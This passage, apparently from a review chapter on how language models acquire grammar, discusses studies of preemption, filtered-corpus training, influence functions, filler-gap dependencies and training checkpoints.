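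Wang and colleagues measured only the unacceptable sentence, using the average surprisal of its words:

preemption effect = surprisal of "Tommy laugh Mary" with other uses removed − its surprisal with rivals removed

If rival sentences like "She made me laugh" block "Tommy laugh Mary", removing them from the training text should make "Tommy laugh Mary" more probable and give a positive result. Across the six verbs and five training runs for each text, the results were mostly negative. With the rivals to "Tommy laugh Mary" removed, the models gave it an even lower probability.

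When Wang and colleagues instead calculated the difference between the two sentences, as the earlier study had done, "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" appeared to show preemption. The difference in method therefore explains much of the conflict between the studies.

The researchers suggest that training on the rival sentence makes the unacceptable one more likely. Verbs like "boil" allow both "She boiled the water" and "She got the water to boil", so a model can learn that the two patterns go together. Training on "made Mary laugh" would then make "laughed Mary" more likely. As support, they measured the model's surprisal at the two test sentences immediately before and after it trained on a batch of text containing a rival sentence. The two values usually moved in the same direction, whereas preemption predicts opposite directions. This is weaker evidence than the retraining, because the test sentences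 share most of their words, so anything that makes "Mary" or "laugh" more predictable would affect both.

The result changed when Wang and colleagues removed the rival construction for all verbs at once, 7,452 sentences in total. This made the unacceptable sentences slightly more probable than removing the same number of other sentences did, as preemption predicts. The effect was mostly similar when they removed the construction only for verbs that take no object, leaving in sentences such as "She got the water to boil". Models may therefore learn something from rival constructions, but from the sentences of many verbs together rather than from each verb separately.

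These results may not generalize. "Smile" had only 15 rival sentences to remove, and the effects for "sneeze" and "smile" became positive when the researchers repeated the experiment without converting words to their basic forms. Larger models trained on more text might also behave differently from the small ones tested. Because the study kept the verb's total frequency equal, it tests only whether rival sentences have a special role and does not show that entrenchment occurs.

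According to *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, five experiments in which people learned artificial languages all supported preemption, and three of them found no entrenchment.

### Extending a restriction to new words

A learner that knows a restriction as a general pattern should apply it to new words of the same kind. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) tested this with adjectives like "asleep" and "afraid". These sound fine after a verb, as in "the cat that was asleep", but odd before a noun, as in "the asleep cat". "Sleeping" means nearly the same as "asleep" but works in both positions, so meaning alone cannot explain the restriction.

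The researchers asked models to choose between the two positions, first with real adjectives and then with invented ones. "Asneld" followed the pattern of "asleep", and "blelming" was the unrestricted adjective. The table shows how often the adjective went before the noun. The human figures come from a 2011 experiment by Boyd and Goldberg, whose participants produced sentences instead of choosing between them.

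| Placed before the noun (%) | "Asleep" and similar | Other real adjectives | "Asneld" and similar | Other invented adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 78 | 62 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5 | 95 | 75 | 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5 | 97.5 | 80 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5 | 97.5 | 70 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.5 | 85 | 42.5 | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45 | 72.5 | 35 | 42.5 |

All five models put the real restricted adjectives before a noun less often than the other real adjectives, although DeepSeek V4-Flash still put the restricted ones there more than half the time. With invented adjectives, people showed a 26-point gap, but the models' gaps were small and went in both directions. GPT-5.4's 10-point preference for the wrong pattern amounts to four choices out of 40, so it is best read as no preference. Two other models, scored by sentence probability, strongly favored the wrong pattern,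 but their results are hard to interpret because that method almost always chose the longer phrase for real adjectives, restricted or not.

When Bonial and colleagues had three of the models sort the invented adjectives into restricted and ordinary ones, the models were right at least 90% of the time. But they evidently did not use this distinction when choosing a sentence.

A second test used invented verbs. Context sentences indicated that "blesp" meant something like selling and "brulm" something like hauling. English speakers say "sold her sister the document" but avoid "hauled her sister the document". GPT-5.4 chose this pattern for 32.5% of the selling verbs and 20% of the hauling verbs, and GPT-4o-mini chose it for 35% and 12.5%. The other models made little or no distinction. Bonial and colleagues don't regard this as a pure case of preemption, because the pattern may clash with the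 meaning of hauling. That could also explain why GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o-mini partly succeeded.

Each time "at" follows "laughed", training makes "at" more probable in that context and other words, including "me", less probable. This is the kind of signal entrenchment requires. But training does not explicitly compare "She made me laugh" with another way to say the same thing. Bonial and colleagues are therefore only partly right to conclude that predicting the next word gives models no direct signal about sentences that never occur, and that models do not learn from absence as people do for this reason.

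Neither Bonial and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues found clear signs of human-like preemption, but they tested different things. Bonial and colleagues' models had never seen the invented words in a rival pattern, so they had to extend a restriction from other words. Wang and colleagues' models had seen each verb in a rival pattern but did not use that evidence as expected.

### What the three accounts make of exceptions

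A learner with abstract rules needs a rule for the passive and a list of verbs that don't follow it. The rule applies to any verb not on the list, which explains why "drop" remained fairly acceptable in the passive after losing nearly all its examples. Graded ratings may partly reflect disagreement between people, which would make them weaker evidence against such a list. Ratings of "Seventeen minutes was required by her speech" formed two clusters, as one would expect if some speakers had "require" on their list and others did not. Ratings of the same sentence with "taken" were spread over the whole scale, which is harder to explain this way. Entrenchment, preemption or meaning is also still needed to explain how a verb gets onto the list.

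Analogy with stored examples explains why the passive of "cost" became more acceptable when "cost" was given the contexts of "drop". It also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that "She made me laugh" seems to support "She laughed me", because the two sentences are similar in meaning and share most of their words. A learner that works by analogy would still prefer the form with more stored examples, and *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* measured this preference. But because similarity only adds support, analogy alone doesn't explain how a competing sentence could make another unacceptable.

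Entrenchment and preemption both come from the usage-based research behind the third account, in which learners combine graded patterns with knowledge of individual words. This account explains how a model can have a general passive and still treat "last" differently from "require". Under this account, learners should also extend the shared behavior of "asleep", "afraid" and similar words to the invented word "asneld", as people apparently do. The models Bonial and colleagues tested had at least partly learned the restriction for the familiar adjectives but did not apply it to new ones, so here their knowledge seems more tied to individual words than people's is.

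## Learning constructions that are rare in or missing from the training text

Leong and Linzen's models still rated "was dropped by" as fairly acceptable after nearly all examples of it were removed from their training text, but that text contained thousands of other verbs in the passive. A harder test is to remove a whole construction. If a model trained on the remaining text can still distinguish correct examples of the construction from incorrect ones, it must have learned to do so from other kinds of sentences. Researchers call such sentences indirect evidence, and they call sentences that contain the construction direct evidence.

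### The filtering method

Researchers write a rule that detects the construction, usually with software that labels parts of speech or grammatical dependencies between words. They delete every sentence the rule matches, train a new model on the rest, and test it on minimal pairs. They also train a second model on the full text to measure how much the direct evidence contributed, and a third on text with the same number of randomly chosen sentences removed to check whether losing text alone did any harm.

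The weak point is the rule for detecting the construction, because any examples it misses stay in the training text and give the model direct evidence. Researchers therefore tend to make their rules too broad, which also removes some unrelated sentences.

### A rare noun phrase

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days". These are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and a number normally comes before the adjective. They found 2,448 of these phrases in the 100-million-word BabyLM text, or about one in every 5,000 utterances. They trained small transformers with and without these utterances, replacing the ones they removed with other text.

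The test had 2,027 items that people had rated as clearly acceptable. For each one, the model had to score the correct phrase above four corrupted versions. One version swapped the adjective and number, and the other three each left out the article, the adjective or the number. The score was SLOR, which corrects for how common the individual words are.

Models trained on the full text passed 70% of the items, and models trained with all the detected examples removed passed 47%. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters passed 83%. Simple models based on two-word and four-word sequences passed none. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, or one half to the fourth power, which treats the four comparisons as independent. But all four involve the same correct phrase. If a model scored the five phrases at random, the correct one would come first a fifth of the time, so 20% is a fairer baseline, though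 47% is still far above it.

The researchers also replaced the phrases with versions in an impossible order, such as "ninety whopping a pages". Models trained on this text passed 37% of the tests for the order they had seen and about 43% of the tests for the real English order they had not seen. The rest of the text evidently gives more support to the order in "a beautiful five days" than to the invented order.

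#### Which other sentences helped

To find the source of this support, Misra and Mahowald removed several related patterns in addition to the phrase itself:

| Pattern removed | Utterances affected | Effect on "a beautiful five days" |
|---|---|---|
| "the usual forty dollars" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "a few plums", "a couple bottles" | 55,373 | Large |
| The same, plus amounts treated as singular ("6 months is a long time") | 62,744 | Large |
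| Enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" or "an" | 571,874 | Large |
| Random utterances without these patterns | 571,874 | Smaller than the three above |

Sentences that treat an amount as a single thing seem to be an important source for learning the phrase. They are about 26 times as common as the phrase itself, and removing them from the training text made the unseen phrases 36.5% less likely on average. The effects were much weaker when the models had also seen real examples of the phrase.

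The result for adjectives and numbers may have a simpler explanation. Adjectives are normally almost 15 times as common as numbers after "a" or "an", which favors "a beautiful five" over "a five beautiful" regardless of what the model knows about the whole phrase. The model based on four-word sequences was also sensitive to this change, but not to the others. This experiment measured only the score of the correct phrase, so it does not show how often the models would have chosen a corrupted version.

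#### Variety among the examples

Misra and Mahowald then returned half of the original examples to the text. Some models got the half with more varied adjectives, numbers and nouns, and others got the half that repeated the same words more often. The varied examples led to higher scores for new phrases, except when the researchers varied only the numbers. Each half had 1,224 examples, so the number of examples cannot explain the difference. The result supports Abbot-Smith and Tomasello's view that a pattern becomes easier to extend when it occurs with many different words.

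### Choosing between "gave her the book" and "gave the book to her"

Part of knowing a construction is knowing when speakers prefer it. When English speakers choose between patterns like "gave the dog a bone" and "gave a bone to the dog", they tend to put the shorter phrase first. For example, most people prefer "She gave it to the boy who signed up for class" to "She gave the boy who signed up for class it". Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, asked whether models learn this preference from sentences with verbs like "give" or from a general tendency in English to put short phrases early.

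They trained small models on 88 million words of BabyLM text, which contained 66,822 such sentences, and altered the text in several ways. For 2,000 test pairs, they calculated

preference = log P(gave Y the X) / length − log P(gave X to Y) / length

and measured how it changed with the relative length of the two phrases. A negative length effect means that the model prefers to put the shorter phrase first.

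| Training text | Length effect |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | −0.174 |
| Every "give" sentence included in both orders | −0.081 |
| Every "give" sentence in the opposite order | −0.012 (not significant) |
| No "give" sentences | −0.048 |
| No verbs with two phrases after them | −0.056 |

"Give" here stands for all verbs that allow both patterns. Without direct evidence, the preference was about 30% as strong as in the original model, so direct evidence accounts for most of it but not all. The weaker preference remained even when the researchers also removed similar patterns with other verbs, such as "sprayed the paint on the wall". Reversing every sentence brought the preference close to zero but did not flip it, as one would expect if the general tendency offset the reversed examples.

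The preference was stronger when the training text contained both orders equally often than when it contained neither, even though the balanced sentences give no reason to favor either order. The balanced sentences may have taught the models how the two patterns work, giving the general tendency more effect.

To test the general tendency, Yao and colleagues rearranged every sentence in the text with no two-phrase verbs. The length effect was −0.064 when shorter phrases always came first, −0.017 when the order was random, and 0.010 when longer phrases came first. It reversed to 0.055 when longer phrases came first and the main word of every phrase came last, as in some other languages. These results show that models can acquire a preference about one construction from the order of words in others. Because the rearranged texts are no longer English, the results can't be used to measure how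 much of the preference the general tendency explains in ordinary models.

People also tend to mention living things before objects. The models showed no reliable overall preference of this kind, even when trained on unaltered text. They favored different word orders for different verbs, such as "write me a letter" but "leave it to me". Models trained without any examples of the construction had similar preferences.

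### Fifteen constructions

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied the filtering method much more widely in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*. They wrote filters for 15 areas of BLiMP, including several kinds of agreement, the passive, reflexive pronouns and words like "ever", and trained models on Wikipedia text with one area filtered out at a time. Removing the direct evidence generally had only modest effects on accuracy. Transformers predicted text better than LSTMs but did about equally well on grammar.

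A small drop in accuracy is more informative for some constructions than for others. With the full text, the transformers chose correctly in 93.5% of pairs like "this mouse" and "this mice", so their accuracy could have fallen a long way. They scored only 47.2% on sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized" and 33.3% on "ever" in questions. We can conclude little from a small drop on these constructions, because the models had not learned them even from the full text.

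The experiment shows that indirect evidence exists, but it doesn't identify which sentences provide it. Misra and Mahowald had to guess which patterns might help and test each guess. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for the helpful sentences without deciding in advance what they should look like.

### Tracing a model's knowledge to training sentences

The obvious way to measure the importance of a training sentence is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. With 2.4 million sentences, that would take 2.4 million training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

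f(without sentence i) − f(with sentence i) ≈ (1/N) · qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here f measures how badly the model does on a set of minimal pairs, and N is the number of training sentences. A positive result means that the sentence helps. The other symbols describe changes to the model's internal settings:

- gᵢ shows how the model's error on training sentence i changes as each setting changes.
- q shows the same for the error on the minimal pairs.
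- H describes how firmly the training text as a whole holds the settings in place.

If gᵢ and q point in similar directions, learning sentence i also improves the model's grammar on the test. H⁻¹ gives less weight to settings that the rest of the text already constrains strongly. Suppose a model had just two settings that mattered equally for the test, and the rest of the text constrained the second four times as strongly as the first. A sentence that affected only the second setting would be a quarter as influential as one that affected only the first.

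For f, Dai and colleagues could not use the percentage of correct choices, since a tiny change in the model usually leaves it the same. They used a measure that changes smoothly:

error on a pair = −log σ(log P(correct sentence) − log P(incorrect sentence))

The function σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The error is large when the model assigns a higher probability to the wrong sentence and close to zero when it assigns a much higher probability to the right one, so sentences that help with difficult pairs count for more. The researchers approximated H⁻¹ because calculating it exactly for a language model would take too much computation. They adjusted the scores so that sentences with large effects on everything would not dominate the ranking.

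#### Removing the influential sentences

Influence scores are only estimates, so Dai and colleagues checked them by retraining. They trained five transformers with 67 million parameters on Wikipedia and ranked every training sentence by influence for each of Patil and colleagues' 15 phenomena. They set aside the sentences that the filters classed as direct evidence and removed the 60,000 most influential of the others, about 2.5% of the text. They then retrained each model from the same starting point and tested it on different pairs from those used for the ranking.

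For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, or 60,000 that shared the most vocabulary with the test. The table gives some of the results:

| Accuracy (%) | Full text | Random sentences removed | Similar vocabulary removed | Influential sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "this mouse" | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
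| Passive | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 80.8 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 64.2 |
| "ever" after "only" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |
| "ever" in questions | 31.0 | 33.0 | 22.8 | 3.7 |

Removing the influential sentences lowered performance more than removing random ones for all 15 phenomena and in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered performance by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon and 0.3 points on the others.

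The largest losses need a different interpretation from the smaller ones. A model that had only lost its knowledge of a construction would fall to about 50%, but several of these models fell far below that, so they came to prefer the wrong sentence. In the question test, for example, the model chooses between "Should I ever join?" and "I should ever join." If many of the influential sentences were ordinary questions, removing them would make any question less likely, and the model would choose the statement more often regardless of what it knew about "ever". Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for poorly learned phenomena, the removal may only shift preferences connected with BLiMP's sentence templates. The losses of 6 to 12 points on well-learned phenomena are better evidence that models learn grammar from indirect sources.

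#### What the influential sentences have in common

The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test than random sentences did (1.15 to 1.33 times as much), but they were much more similar in structure to the tested constructions. To measure structural similarity, Dai and colleagues broke each filter into its conditions and counted how many structural conditions each sentence met. For the 11 phenomena where this was informative, the influential sentences met these conditions at 1.3 to 62 times the rate of random sentences, with a median of 4.7.

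One of the reflexive tests has sentences like "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". An influential training sentence for it was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." In both, a noun comes between the subject and the reflexive pronoun that refers to it, but in the training sentence that noun is in a prepositional phrase instead of a relative clause. Liu and Kim found a similar result with their searchable memory, where retrieving sentences with the right structure helped more than retrieving sentences with similar words.

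Related phenomena also shared some of their influential sentences. Two phenomena from the same area of BLiMP had 11.7% of these sentences in common on average, compared with 5.8% for phenomena from different areas and about 2.5% expected for two random sets of the same size. When the researchers grouped the phenomena by this overlap alone, three of the five BLiMP areas with more than one phenomenon formed separate groups, including subject-verb agreement.

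#### Direct and indirect evidence compared

Direct evidence made up at most 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any phenomenon, with a median of 5.7%. Indirect evidence makes up most of these lists because there is much more of it in the training text, not because a typical direct example matters less. For sentences like "There aren't many lights darkening", direct evidence was 1.2% of the training text but 14.9% of the top 60,000 sentences and 90% of the top 100.

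For five phenomena, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 sentences of direct evidence. This lowered accuracy less than removing the influential indirect sentences did. For agreement across a relative clause, accuracy fell to 69.1% without the direct sentences and to 64.2% without the indirect ones. The comparison is uneven, though, because they chose the direct sentences at random and the indirect ones for their influence. They also removed only 13% to 87% of the direct evidence, depending on the phenomenon, so the models still had examples to learn from.

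### What counts as the same construction

All these results depend on how researchers separate direct from indirect evidence. The filter for "this mouse" removes a sentence only if its noun is on a list of 450 nouns from BLiMP. "It is not positioned to compete with those products" therefore counts as indirect evidence, although "those products" is an ordinary example of the construction. The filters for the passive and for one type of subject-verb agreement work the same way. For these phenomena, success after filtering shows that models can extend a familiar construction to new words, as BERT did with unseen subject-verb pairs, but not that they can learn the construction without seeing examples of it.

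Filters based on sentence structure avoid this problem but depend on parsing software. When Dai and colleagues rebuilt the passive filter with a newer version of the software and a small change in formatting, it matched 4.3% of the training sentences instead of 2.7%. They did not check by hand how many direct examples remained among their influential sentences. Any that the filter missed would probably have ended up among those sentences, because the search was for the sentences that helped most.

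Yao and colleagues checked 4,000 of the sentences that their rule had left in the text and found one that it should have removed. From this they estimated that about 2,250 such sentences remained among some 9 million, and they added the same number of reversed sentences to cancel them out. They call the estimate a conservative upper limit, but finding one case in a sample of 4,000 is also compatible with a true total of around 10,000. A stricter way of identifying the construction gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring.

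Misra and Mahowald's rule found 17 of 18 examples in a final check. To be safe, they assumed it had missed 300 in the whole text and tested whether so few could matter by adding 300 phrases in an impossible order to the training text. The models' scores on that order hardly changed. This makes it less likely that missed examples explain the 47%, but it doesn't rule it out. The researchers themselves say that the rest of English supports "a beautiful five days" and not the impossible orders, so 300 real examples might teach a model more than 300 impossible ones.

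Whether a model can learn a construction without direct evidence also depends on whether the construction has fixed words. In *BabyLM's First Constructions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) tested models on phrases like "day after day", in which the same noun appears twice. They took phrases with "upon" that never occurred in the training text and hid one of the nouns. The best model trained on 100 million words gave the correct noun an average probability of 81%. The training text probably included the pattern with other nouns, and the model may have just copied the visible noun.

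The same model did worse on "much less" than on "let alone", which means nearly the same thing in sentences like "He has not been put on trial, much less found guilty". It gave the hidden words "much" and "less" probabilities of 62% and 52%, compared with about 94% for each word of "let alone". The training text contains "much less" 765 times and "let alone" 439 times, but only about 100 of the uses of "much less" have this meaning. The model was also barely better than chance at telling idioms from literal uses of the same words. A model can't infer from related structures that English uses these particular words, so they have to appear in its training text.

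### When indirect evidence fails

Other experiments found that indirect evidence was of little use. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* describes adding invented words to 16 million words of Wikipedia, with each word appearing up to 100 times. The words were single tokens without endings, so a small masked model could learn about them only from the added sentences. These sentences came in three kinds, shown here for an invented name, "wug", that refers to a woman:

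| Added sentence | Relation to the test sentence "wug has devoted herself" |
|---|---|
| "wug has devoted herself" | Identical |
| "wug is painting herself" | Same structure, different words |
| "wug judges her work" | Different structure and words |

Identical sentences helped with all seven kinds of grammar tested. Sentences with the same structure but different words helped with only about half of them, and sentences with a different structure rarely helped and in one case did harm. Examples like "every lion hunts what no prey can wug" should show that "wug" takes an object, since "what" is its object. But the more of these the model saw, the worse it became at recognizing that "wug" takes an object, probably because nothing came after the verb.

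This seems to conflict with Misra and Mahowald's results, but their models had to work out a new combination of familiar words and had tens of thousands of related sentences to learn from, whereas the models here had to learn a fact about one new word from at most 100 sentences. Wei and colleagues found that BERT needed about 100 examples of a verb even when the examples were direct. This study also had no human participants, so it does not show how readily people would make the same inferences.

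#### Sentences with a missing phrase

The most persistent failures involve filler-gap dependencies, in which a phrase appears away from its usual position and leaves a gap there. In "I know what Mary bought", the filler "what" is the object of "bought", and the gap is after the verb. Linguists see the same relationship in several constructions:

- "It is these snacks that Mary bought" (a cleft)
- "These snacks, Mary bought" (topicalization)
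- "These snacks are tough to buy"

If a model represented all filler-gap constructions in the same way, learning more about one should improve the others. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, tested this with the LSTM from Gulordava and colleagues' study. The original network handled simple versions of every construction except topicalization. The researchers added 864 sentences based on the cleft pattern, half with a gap and half without, to its 3 million training sentences and retrained it.

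To measure what the network had learned, they calculated

filler effect = surprisal with a filler − surprisal without a filler

at the point just after the verb. The effect should be negative when there is a gap there, because a filler makes the gap less surprising, and positive when an object such as "the cheese" fills the position. The added clefts did not help with topicalization. They also made the network worse at recognizing where gaps are impossible in sentences with "tough". Howitt and colleagues conclude that the network learns each construction separately.

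A second experiment weakens that conclusion. The researchers added 864 sentences based on topicalization itself, and the network still learned only half of the pattern. It learned to predict a gap after a filler, but it still gave "the cheese" a higher probability in "The snacks, Mary bought the cheese last week" than in "In fact, Mary bought the cheese last week". Since even direct examples did not fully teach the network topicalization, the failure of clefts to teach it is not strong evidence that the network treats the two constructions separately. A network that learned more from direct examples would be a better test.

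Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2026), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, examined sentences in which one gap is acceptable only because the sentence contains another. For example, "Which book did she return without reading?" has gaps after both "return" and "reading", but "Which book did she return the key without reading?" is unacceptable. The title refers to the argument that people must be born with some knowledge of grammar because they could not learn all of it from the language they hear. Other researchers had concluded that neural networks could learn filler-gap dependencies from ordinary text, which would undermine that argument.

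Lan and colleagues tested seven models, ranging from networks trained on 8.6 million tokens of speech to children to GPT-3 and GPT-J. They found that the models did not adequately learn sentences with two gaps from amounts of text comparable to what children hear. One model improved considerably when they retrained it with extra examples, so its design was not the only obstacle. The ordinary text seems to have contained too little evidence. This does not necessarily mean that people have inborn knowledge, because a different kind of learner might learn more from the same text.

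Speech to children is the most relevant text for that argument, but examples of each construction are hard to find in it. For *What Exactly do Children Receive in Language Acquisition?* (2026), Zhou, Dai and colleagues built a program that identifies filler-gap constructions in 57 collections of English conversations with children, and used it to filter training text for language models. Dai and colleagues, who all worked on that study, cite it as another case in which models failed to generalize.

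*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) suggests that the failure is partial. It examines a BabyLM model at several stages of training to test whether the parts of its representations that handle questions with "what" or "who" also work for topicalization, which is much rarer. The results suggest that the model develops some mechanisms shared by both constructions, but that these remain sensitive to the particular words or constructions involved. The model also needed far more text than people do to reach a comparable level.

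The available evidence resembled the target more closely on the surface in the successes than in the failures. "A few days" and "a beautiful five days" both begin with "a" and end in a plural noun, and the sentence about ESPN's personalities has its subject, verb and reflexive pronoun in the same order as the test sentences. Clefts and topicalized sentences share little except the relationship between filler and gap. This pattern fits the analogy and graded-pattern accounts better than one in which a model applies a fully abstract rule as soon as it learns it, at least for networks of this size. Nobody has yet run these filtering experiments on a model close to the size of current ones.

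## Whether general patterns or individual words are learned first

The three accounts differ on the order in which models learn. Under the rule account, a pattern should appear for a whole class of words at once, while under the other two, learning should start with individual words. Tests on finished models don't reveal this order, but researchers can test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Two studies that used checkpoints seem to conflict. One found that models start with the frequencies of particular word forms, and the other found that a model distinguished classes of verbs before it distinguished individual verbs.

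### From single words to longer sequences

Early in training, a model's predictions roughly follow how often words occur. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five 124-million-parameter models with GPT-2's design and had their checkpoints continue pieces of text. After 100 training steps (each one an update on a batch of text), 99.8% of the generated tokens were "the", a comma or a period. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first". By 10,000 steps, the models generally wrote coherent sentences.

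The researchers also compared the models' predictions with statistics from the training text. A single-word statistic is a word's overall frequency, and longer ones take the preceding words into account. For the last word of "near the bikes are", the first three are

single-word: P(are)

two-word: P(are | bikes)

three-word: P(are | the bikes)

The models' predictions were closest to single-word statistics at around step 1,000, then to two-, three-, four- and five-word statistics, in that order. The models also learned common tokens earlier, and a token's frequency explained 76% of the variation in when they learned to predict it.

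Later work found the same sequence in a much wider range of models. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two designs that are not transformers. They tried to predict the probability a model gives a word from the word's frequency, its five-word statistic and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. These three measures explained 86% to 98% of the variation when the influence of frequency peaked. The share then fell, most in the largest models, but stayed above half.

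Word frequency still has some influence after this early stage. Michaelov and colleagues found that models continue to give common words more probability than the five-word statistics justify, similar to BERT's preference for the more common verb form. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that Pythia models encode word frequency along a single direction in their internal representations. This direction is absent at the start of training and appears within a few thousand steps. Fully trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models also have one.

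### Three stages in learning agreement

In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett looked for similar stages in subject-verb agreement. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size has ten models, which differ in their random starting point and the order of their training text. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released most of these models in *PolyPythias*. Michaelov and Arnett tested the models on sentences like "The athletes near the bike know", with every combination of singular and plural nouns, and on versions without the middle phrase. They reported accuracy separately for each combination.

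At first, the models preferred the more common verb form whatever the subject was. They nearly always preferred "is", which occurs 2.06 billion times in their training text, to "are", which occurs 0.82 billion times. With other verbs, they preferred the plural form, which is more common than the singular. This preference was much weaker for "stimulate", whose two forms are also the closest in frequency of the verbs tested (2.2 to 1).

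Between about steps 128 and 512, the models began to follow the noun just before the verb. They improved on "The athletes are" but got worse at "The athlete near the bikes is". After that, they improved on all the combinations. The table shows which sentences a model would get right if it relied entirely on one of these approaches:

| Correct sentence | Chooses the more common form | Follows the preceding noun | Follows the subject |
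|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete near the bike is | Right | Right | Right |
| The athlete near the bikes is | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The athletes near the bike are | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| The athletes near the bikes are | Wrong | Right | Right |

The first two approaches each get half of these sentences right, so average accuracy would stay at 50% while the model switched from one to the other.

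Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the first two stages reflect the move from single-word to two-word statistics. Verbs whose singular form splits into two tokens, such as "admires", went through the same stages later, which supports this. Predicting the second token of "admires" from the noun takes a three-word statistic, because the noun is two tokens back. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) notes that Pythia models' predictions match two- and three-word statistics most closely at around step 1,000, so the models were approaching that point when they began to follow the preceding noun.

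It is unclear how general the second stage is. A model that had learned only two-word statistics would predict "are" after "bikes" because it had seen the two together. A model that had grouped plural nouns into a class could also predict "are" after a plural noun it had never seen before "are". Wei and colleagues tested familiar and unfamiliar pairs separately in BERT, but Michaelov and Arnett did not do this with their models, and they leave open whether the models follow strict word statistics or have a more general ability to use longer contexts. Van der Wal and colleagues found that information about parts of speech and sentence structure in these models' representations starts to improve only around step 1,000. This makes word pairs a plausible explanation for the second stage, although Van der Wal and colleagues did not test grammatical number specifically.

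Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, looked for the features that the one-billion-parameter Pythia model uses for subject-verb agreement. They trained a second network to describe several checkpoints with one shared list of features, then estimated how much each feature helped the model choose the right verb at each checkpoint. After a billion tokens, or about 500 steps, the important features included detectors for the word piece "-ists" and for the noun "woman". After 4 billion tokens, they included a detector for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "bloggers".

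Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models gradually build more abstract features from token-specific ones, as the graded account predicts. The contrast between the two kinds of feature is less sharp than this suggests. A detector for "-ists" already covers many nouns, and the researchers worked out what each feature does by reading the passages that activated it most.

### Verb classes before individual verbs

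Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied 450 checkpoints of GPT-2 small from a training run of 400,000 steps. The run is one of several that Stanford CRFM (2021), a research center, published for research on how models learn.

Jian and Manning used four classes of verbs and compared them in pairs that take the same preposition:

| Class | Number of verbs | Opening of a test sentence | What usually comes next |
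|---|---|---|---|
| Giving | 35 | "Chipotle gave away free burritos to the" | A recipient |
| Motion | 36 | "Toby accordingly goes to the" | A place |
| Reciprocal | 16 | "Cherry recalled Orr had refused to speak with the" | Another participant |
| Spraying and loading | 16 | "Ray and Devon then sprayed the table with the" | A substance |

For each verb, they averaged the model's next-word probabilities over all the sentences with that verb, then measured how much these averages differed between verbs.

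#### Measuring the distance between predictions

The measure was Jensen-Shannon divergence, which gives the distance between two sets of probabilities, P and Q:

D(P, Q) = H((P + Q) / 2) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(P) = −Σ P(word) · log P(word)

The formula subtracts the average entropy of the two predictions from the entropy of their mixture. If the predictions are identical, mixing them changes nothing and the distance is 0. If they have no words in common, mixing them raises the entropy as much as possible and the distance is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

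Suppose that only two words could come next, with these invented probabilities:

| Verb | "public" | "airport" |
|---|---|---|
| give | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| sell | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| go | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The distance between "give" and "sell" is then 0.01, while "go" is 0.37 from "give" and 0.28 from "sell". "Give" and "sell" are in the same class, so the small distance between them reflects differences between individual verbs. The larger distances reflect the difference between their class and that of "go".

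#### What separated first

Jian and Manning counted a verb as part of its class once it was significantly closer to verbs of that class than to verbs of the other. They took a rise in the average distance between verbs of the same class as a sign that the model was learning about individual verbs. For giving and motion verbs, the classes separated 50 steps before the distances within them began to rise. For the other two classes, both changes began at the same time. Verbs of the same class then kept moving apart until the end of training, long after the distance between the classes had peaked.

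For comparison, Jian and Manning built a simple program that only counts which words occur near each verb. As it processed more text, its representations of verbs of giving first moved apart and then came closer together, and the verb classes separated only after that. They conclude that GPT-2 tends to learn abstractions first, unlike a learner that stores examples.

In two further tests, they again found no sign that individual words are learned before classes of words. One test compared verbs that need an object with verbs that don't, as in "The truck hadn't astounded" and "The truck hadn't fallen". GPT-2 began to separate these in its first 100 training steps. That may not require much grammar, since a period often follows "fallen" but rarely follows "astounded", and periods are among the first tokens a model learns to predict.

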